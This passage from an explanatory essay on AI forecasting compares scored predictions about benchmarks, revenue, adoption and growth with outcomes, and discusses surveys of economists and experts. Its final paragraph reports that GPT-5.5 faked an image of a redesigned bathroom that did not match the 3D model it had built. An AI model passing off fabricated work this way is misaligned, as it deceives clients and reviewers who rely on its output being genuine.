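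Electrification may also explain only part of the rise in productivity in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. David and Wright regard this change in the labour market as largely separate from the new factories, although the two coincided. Without it, the same motors might have raised productivity less or later.

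British factories adopted electricity later than American ones but quickly caught up, using it to about the same extent by the end of the 1930s. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, about three times the rate before the First World War but far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American high schools, which supplied workers who could readily learn new routines. The delay and the size of the gain therefore depend on the country as well as the technology, and a country that adopts late can copy what others have worked out.

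The comparison also assumes that the new technology is as important as the old one. The economist Robert Gordon rejected this assumption for computers in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000). American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, as David's analogy had led people to hope. But Gordon found no acceleration in the trend of total factor productivity in the 88 per cent of the economy outside durable manufacturing, the sector that makes computers. In all six countries they studied, Edquist and Henrekson found the fastest productivity growth in the industries that produced the new equipment. In the 1920s, by contrast, the gains were spread across the industries that used electric motors.

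Lists of these delays also suffer from selection bias. Economists recognise general-purpose technologies mostly in hindsight, so the lists leave out technologies that looked just as promising but never raised productivity much. A slow start is therefore poor evidence that a large effect will follow. David and Wright themselves warned against using electricity to predict the path of computers. They thought the history showed that it was too early to be disappointed, but did not show whether or when productivity would surge.

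## AI forecasts whose dates have passed

Few forecasts about AI are old enough to score, and most of those looked only one to three years ahead. They are easier to judge than forecasts from the 1960s because their organisers usually asked for numbers or probabilities and set rules in advance for settling each question.

### Benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad

In 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including from AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. They include questions about benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk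 forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
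| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four are capability forecasts. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent from the experts.

The four mistakes are related, because all four results depended on how fast AI improves in general, so a forecaster who misjudged that would have gone wrong on every question. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

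The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technical progress in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

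Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen. Still, the result is consistent with the success of trend methods in Mullins's collection and in forecasts of energy costs.

### Capability forecasts for the end of 2025

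From December 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 took part. The results in the table come from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Question | Kind | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts' reference score = 1) | Capability | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
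| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | Capability | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | Capability | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | Capability | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Capability | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Capability, as the company judges it | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
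| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Capability, as the company judges it | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for model autonomy | Capability, as the company judges it | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Adoption | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | Social response | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

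Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, which seems slightly generous. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on an outcome of 66.3 per cent, which it later corrected to 72.6. The forecasts were therefore well below the outcome on two of the five benchmarks, somewhat above it on one and almost exact on two.

One of the exact forecasts, the one for FrontierMath, was also easier than it looks. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored about 24 per cent on the benchmark, when the previous best was 2 per cent. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered after that announcement, so most of them had to foresee a rise to 40 per cent from 24 rather than from 2. The RE-Bench outcome is uncertain because it comes from one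 model's results on only five of the seven problems.

Forecasters gave reasons for some of the forecasts that proved wrong. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, many assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny. On biological and similar risks, they doubted that a model could help an expert devise a truly new threat. But OpenAI's definition of "high" risk also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated this.

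AI Digest recruited the forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters of them had worked on or studied AI, most for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Because the sample was unusual, their accuracy is weak evidence of how well economists or the public would have done.

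A panel of experts forecast the best FrontierMath score less accurately than the AI Digest volunteers did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which consists of 339 leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists who answer new questions each month. In mid-2025, when the best published score was 19 per cent, the median expert forecast 31 per cent by the end of the year. The outcome was about ten points higher. The volunteers had come within a point of the outcome when forecasting twice as far ahead.

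People who expected even faster progress than the volunteers tended to overshoot. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the AI Digest survey, reviewed her answers and found that they were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It forecast that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5 per cent.

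*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the scenario an overall score of about 0.65 for 2025, where 1 means that a quantity kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. This figure depends on debatable choices. It is an average across categories, whereas the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which it considers less informative. The length of coding task that AI could handle grew at 0.66 of the pace on the scenario's original graph, but that graph contained an error. The score is 1.04 when measured against a central run of the underlying model.

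Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and on the expert panel underestimated what AI would be able to do in 2025, while the people most convinced that rapid progress was coming overestimated it.

### Panel forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of the panel's later forecasts went out of date almost at once. In late 2025 the experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent within weeks of the survey closing.

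The jump was smaller than it looks in percentages. A reader pointed out beneath the institute's article that the section had only 15 problems, so the forecast for 2026 meant about two solved, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast was still much too low, but on a test this small, a few lucky answers can change the score a lot.

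METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks a system can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the best system could complete tasks of up to 1.5 hours 80 per cent of the time. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left.

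In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved mathematics problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The median expert on the panel gave a 10 per cent probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by the end of 2030 and 60 per cent by the end of 2040.

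AI did so about a year later. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

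The panel's question could still resolve as "no" for 2027, because it requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Many of the more sceptical forecasters thought the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible, whatever AI could do, because the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. They may have misread the question, which requires a report of a solution, not a prize. Either way, the 10 per cent partly reflects views about the institute's timetable and probably understates what the panel thought of AI's chances.

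Other sceptics did make a claim about capability. One mathematician on the panel thought that current AI could not do this kind of creative work, and others expected that it would take entirely new designs. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would have the result within a year and a half. One sceptic dismissed such statements as coming from "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Discounting company forecasts was sensible, given what companies had promised about Picturephones and driverless cars, but Hassabis's forecast was only about two months too early, although a different company produced the result first.

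Even some forecasters who had overestimated AI in 2025 underestimated it in 2026. Cotra listed five things that she thought AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. The autumn's proofs are strong evidence against that prediction, unless "from scratch" includes choosing the problem.

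### Revenue and use at work

The AI Digest forecasters' largest error was expecting the three companies' annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach $16 billion. It reached $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey itself. The starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, not December. Epoch AI puts the correct total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times (16 ÷ 4.7), and the same growth from the correct starting point gives:

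3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $21.8 billion

The outdated figure therefore accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest is a real underestimate of growth, since revenue grew about 4.8 times in the year. Some forecasters may also have thought the question was about total revenue for 2025, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly read it that way. Nine referred to the annualised figure, and the others were vague.

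Cotra also underestimated revenue, with a forecast of about $17 billion. Her forecasts were too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she described as "the reverse of the conventional wisdom" about AI forecasts. This is also the reverse of the popular view of older technologies. She suspects that she made the conventional mistake in earlier years, but she had not recorded clear predictions. *AI 2027* came closest on revenue, but its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI alone was still slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion.

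The expert panel's median forecast was that people would use generative AI in 4 per cent of American work hours at the end of 2025. The actual share was probably about 6 per cent. AI CERTs, a certification company, quotes a Federal Reserve study that found 5.7 per cent in August 2025, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work* gives 6.3 per cent for the second quarter of 2026.

The starting figure was wrong here too, but correcting it has the opposite effect. Murphy and colleagues told the experts that the share was 2 per cent in September 2024, and the economists who run the underlying survey later revised their estimate for late 2024 to 4.1 per cent. The experts underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, expecting the share to double in a little over a year when it rose by about half. If use keeps rising at the same pace, it will be a little over 8 per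 cent at the end of 2027, almost exactly what the panel forecast for that date.

Revenue and hours of use can give different impressions of adoption. A company's revenue can rise because existing customers pay for much heavier use, as programmers do when they run AI agents all day, while the share of working hours in which people use AI barely changes. Revenue also leaves out everyone who uses a free version. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that general-purpose assistants able to operate a computer would struggle to find many users in 2025. Revenue figures would have hidden this, because specialised coding agents sold very well that year.

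Neither measure shows how much more the economy produces. Suppose a firm pays $1 million for AI and its output does not change. The AI company's sales rise by $1 million, but the buyer's value added (its sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs) falls by the same amount, so total output is no higher. Total output rises only if the buyer produces more, or if the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Firms that keep paying presumably expect to benefit, so revenue is some evidence that AI is useful to them. But they may be experimenting or trying to keep up with competitors.

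Surveys of time saved come closer to measuring an effect. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the saving at 2.0 per cent of all American work hours in the last quarter of 2025, or about a third of the hours in which people used the tools. These are workers' own estimates, and the time saved may not increase output, because someone who finishes a report early may go home instead of starting another. The panel did not forecast time saved for that date.

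### Public concern

Forecasters expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold in 2025, to 2 per cent. The share rose by roughly 50 per cent. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought job losses and fears about safety would make AI a leading public issue within the year.

This is the only scored question here about how society would respond to AI, so it is weak evidence that technologists overestimate social effects. Epoch AI suspects that many people just chose a small round number. The measure is also a poor guide to concern about AI, because each person names the most important problem, and someone who worries a lot about AI can still answer "inflation". Cotra would have preferred to forecast AI's average rank among public issues, but knew of no regular poll that measured it.

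### From one-year forecasts to long-run ones

Forecasters' accuracy on these short-run questions had little relation to their long-run views, so it is a poor guide to whose long-run views to trust. The AI Futures Project notes that the AI Digest forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. Forecasters who expected it after 2030 were just as accurate about 2025, so the group's accuracy is little evidence that AI is on course to reach it in 2030. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

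One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether high benchmark scores mean that AI is close to doing real work. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A correct forecast of the RE-Bench score is compatible with either view.

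One year of fast growth isn't much of a guide to later growth either. If the three companies' revenue kept multiplying by 4.8 each year, it would pass $15 trillion by the end of 2029, about half the size of the American economy. Growth has to slow well before that, and we can learn almost nothing about when from the error in a forecast for 2025. Forecasters of nuclear power faced the same problem in the 1970s.

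Effects that depend on reorganisation may not appear within three years. In the first decades of factory electrification, a three-year forecast that motors would spread and productivity would rise only slowly would usually have been right, but it would have given no warning of the surge in the 1920s. The 2022 tournament did include questions about economic effects, such as the share of people in the labour force in OECD countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, but those questions come due in 2030.

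## Surveys that ask about AI capability and AI impact separately

Most surveys ask about AI's capability or its impact, but not both, so they can't show which one respondents disagree about. A few researchers have asked the same people about both, and their results also show how much a forecast can change when only the question is different.

### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Together they gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2047. They gave the same chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116, 69 years later. Both dates were much earlier than in the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 and 2164.

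Grace and colleagues defined full automation as the point when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Both questions therefore ask for capability forecasts with a condition about cost. The gap between the answers is not a forecast of slow adoption, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents it as one, on the grounds that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

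If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates.

One explanation is that people react differently to the words "task" and "occupation", even when the two questions describe the same event. Another is that an occupation is more than its tasks, because someone has to decide what needs doing and take responsibility for it. The questions also differed in other ways. People who were asked about full automation had already been asked when particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, which may have reminded them of the hardest cases. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

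An earlier survey led by Grace also found a late date for full automation. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years. But if the question's wording affected the answers, repeating it would also repeat that effect.

Small changes in a threshold can matter as much as changes in wording. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to do 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years, and the same chance of being able to do 99 per cent of them within 50 years.

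In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one of its kind. The survey's respondents therefore gave their dates before nearly all the AI results that have since proved forecasters right or wrong.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated capability from impact much more carefully. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents took eight hours on average. Few of the invited economists took part, and those who did were younger and more often European than the rest, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups.

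Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. The table lists some of the abilities in each scenario, with the average probability that economists assigned to that scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person a day | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
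| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Prize-winning novels, and the negotiation of the book contract |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
| Economists' probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

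The instructions stated that the scenarios described AI capabilities, not adoption, which regulation, social norms or slow integration might slow. An AI system counted as having an ability only if it could do the task as reliably as a professional, for no more than the professional's pay.

Economists thus gave a 61.4 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress. AI experts gave 62 per cent and superforecasters 55. All the groups then forecast economic growth, first on their overall view of the future and then on the assumption that progress would be rapid. These are their median forecasts of average yearly growth in American output:

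| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth over the five years to 2025 averaged 2.4 per cent. Economists therefore expected AI to become much more capable while the economy grew at about its recent rate. On these medians, even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the growth forecast for the late 2040s by only one percentage point. No group forecast growth close to the 30 per cent a year that some economic models allow.

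The extra point of growth a year that the economists expected under rapid progress would make the American economy about 25 per cent larger by 2050 than their overall forecasts imply. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050 if progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's part in this fall by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which the share falls to 59.2 per cent because of ageing and other trends. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million people, is roughly 11 million, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs.

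The growth forecasts for 2025–29 are a weak test of what people think capable AI would do, because they stop at the beginning of 2030 and the scenarios describe AI's abilities at the end of that year. A respondent could believe that such AI would transform the economy and still forecast ordinary growth for the years before it exists. The forecasts for the late 2040s don't have this problem.

### Criticism of the scenario question

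In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used an earlier version of the scenario question, asking its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. It then mistakenly reported the answers as probabilities. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win. The institute agreed and corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

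Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice among a future panel of experts, which avoids the mistake. But they also gave respondents the earlier panel's predictions in the instructions, including an average share of 47.9 per cent for moderate progress. The economists' average probability for moderate progress was 47.4 per cent. That may be a coincidence, but some respondents may have started from the figure they were shown.

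Critics also complained that the slow scenario was already ambitious and that respondents could not answer "none of these". Someone who expected AI to stall in 2026 had to choose slow progress, the same answer as someone who expected robots to be loading dishwashers. One of the researchers replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match and that the question was not meant to cover extreme outcomes. That is a fair defence, but the 38.6 per cent for slow progress still includes some people who expected considerably less.

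### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how capable AI will become. If so, people who agreed about AI's capabilities would mostly agree about economic growth. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variation in their respondents' forecasts.

The first two forecasters below are an example from Karger and colleagues, and the other two are invented to resemble the economists more closely. Each overall forecast is an average of the forecaster's two growth rates, weighted by the chance of rapid progress.

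| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| C | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.1% |
| D | 20% | 5% | 3% | 3.4% |

If B adopted A's 40 per cent chance of rapid AI progress, B's forecast would rise to 3.8 per cent. That would close about two-thirds of the gap between them, so A and B disagree mainly about AI. C and D disagree mainly about the economy, since C's forecast would rise only from 2.1 to 2.2 per cent if C adopted D's 20 per cent chance of rapid progress.

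The actual calculation uses variances and includes each respondent's own uncertainty, which they expressed by giving a range as well as a best guess. For economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, this uncertainty made up more than 80 per cent of the total variance. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16.1 per cent, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress made up 0.3 per cent. For forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement made up 39.7 and 0.2 per cent.

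These results contradict Cunningham, at least for the people in this survey. But the 0.3 per cent is so small partly because economists expected so little from rapid progress. That component of the variance is

(variance in the chance of rapid progress) × (growth if rapid − growth otherwise)²

Half the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 per cent, and on average they expected it to add only about a percentage point to growth. If they had all expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20 per cent a year, these differences in probability would have been the main source of disagreement. The survey also included few people with the most extreme views in the AI industry, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Cunningham could still be right about the argument between those people and most economists.

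The method has another weakness, which is that it combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario. It therefore counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. A rough calculation suggests that this matters little. Economists' probabilities for slow progress, leaving rapid progress aside, had a standard deviation of perhaps 0.35, and their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by 0.6 points. Squaring the product and dividing by the total variance gives

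(0.35 × 0.6)² ÷ 1.49² ≈ 2 per cent

so about 2 of the 16 points may belong on the other side. Respondents may also have imagined different machines when they read the same description. Those who departed from the text usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its results fit the main finding. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the figure in the main survey. Yet the median growth forecast to 2030 was 2.5 per cent in both surveys, and for the late 2040s it was 3.0 per cent on the panel and 2.5 per cent in the main survey.

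Many of the people with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an ageing population and political trouble, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Some thought AI might change the world so much that output would no longer be a useful measure.

### The panel's dates and its ratings of importance

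In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about artificial general intelligence, using its definition that includes conditions on cost and sale. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

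The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI comes this century and a 50 per cent chance that, if it does, it comes by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only 40 per cent, though 2050 is easily misread as the year by which they thought AGI more likely than not. Their conditional date for a 75 per cent chance was 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50 per cent in about 2057.

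The panel also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of mattering about as much as electricity, a 24 per cent chance of mattering as much as agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Both groups had raised their ratings since mid-2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

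These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates experts gave for AGI, because they seem to make the effect more likely than the capability. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance (24 + 11) that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, but their dates imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Perhaps they thought AI could matter that much without outperforming the best professionals in every office job. Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians, since a few very high answers can pull up an average.

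The ratings also fit poorly with the panel's growth forecasts, which suggest a good decade rather than a transformation. In February the median expert expected growth of 3.0 per cent a year in the late 2040s, with a 10 per cent chance of more than about 6 per cent. A technology could matter as much as agriculture without raising growth, since early farming spread over thousands of years. But "as important as agriculture" isn't a measurable quantity, and people may choose such words less carefully than they would choose a growth rate.

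### Faster AI research and its consequences

A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar split on a more dramatic possibility. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently AI developers use it. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew in two years by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

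The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5 and 18 per cent. Evidence about capability would therefore resolve most of their disagreement about the speed of AI research.

METR also asked the experts and superforecasters about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming that progress had become three or even ten times as fast did not close the gap. The experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would cause enormous change, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human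 intervention to prevent it. With only 18 people, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have been different.

Interviews with AI researchers had similar results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities. They largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and eventually develop AI themselves. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

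### Why the growth forecasts are so modest

The economists' forecasts may reflect their knowledge of how slowly past technologies spread. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned slow and uneven diffusion, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Their adoption forecasts were consistent with this. They expected people to use generative AI in 10.1 per cent of American work hours overall at the beginning of 2030, and in 24.2 per cent if progress was rapid. If AI is absent from three-quarters of work hours even with rapid progress, a forecast of 3.3 per cent growth is not obviously too low.

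Slow diffusion explains the later forecasts less well. In the rapid-progress scenario, economists expected people to use AI in 62 per cent of work hours by 2050, yet they forecast economic growth only 0.2 percentage points higher than in the late 2020s. They may have expected a further delay between use and productivity. If AI took as long as electricity did to raise productivity, its largest effects would come after 2050. They also mentioned obstacles unrelated to delay, including trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. A shrinking workforce also offsets part of the productivity gain they expected. In the same scenario, their median forecast was for output per hour to grow 4 per cent a year, about twice the current rate.

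Respondents may instead have started from past growth and adjusted too little, without taking the scenario seriously. The survey showed a prominent chart of past growth beside the question, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied on it too much. Superforecasters cited historical trends more than any other reason. Some answers also seem too modest for the scenario, which includes AI that can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots that can do every job in an advanced factory. Economists forecast 6 per cent unemployment in that scenario in 2050. Herbert Simon's argument from comparative advantage could justify such a figure, but only if machines remain scarce enough that people still have work worth paying for.

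Under the rapid scenario, the panel's computer scientists gave a median forecast of 5 per cent growth to 2030, compared with 3 per cent from its economists. This could be because computer scientists take AI's capabilities more seriously or because they know less about how slowly firms change.

Researchers could test for anchoring by showing the chart of past growth to a random half of respondents. They could also ask respondents to forecast growth at a stated level of AI use, which would separate beliefs about diffusion from beliefs about effects. For now, the history of diffusion is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030. It is a much weaker reason to expect modest growth in the late 2040s if AI has by then been able to do most human work for more than fifteen years.

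## Adoption and effects of AI observed so far

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to become much more capable while the economy grew at about its usual rate. American data up to late 2026 fit that forecast. AI can do far more paid work than it could a year earlier, but output per hour is growing at an ordinary pace.

### Paid work that AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete paid freelance projects. The 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges compared its work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if the judges thought a reasonable client would accept its work.

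When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8 per cent in mid-2026, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, succeeded on 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects. The next-best scores were 21.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

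Some of the rise up to mid-2026 may come from better test conditions. The Center gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise drafts. The index excludes projects that need physical work or conversation with a client, so 41.3 per cent is not the share of all remote work that AI can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

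The index measures capability, because an agent can succeed without anyone hiring it. Whether hiring it makes sense depends on the cost of finding out which projects it got right. Suppose a client can pay a freelancer $200, or first let an AI try for $50 and pay the freelancer only if it fails. Trying the AI first saves money if

success rate × $200 > $50 + cost of checking the work

At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, the left side is about $32, so the client loses money even if checking is free. At 41.3 per cent it is about $83, and the client saves money if checking costs less than $33. These prices are illustrative, but they show how capability can rise for some time without affecting use before it suddenly makes AI worth trying, as in the threshold model of diffusion.

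Checking AI's work is hard to automate. An AI judge used by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the picture did not match it.

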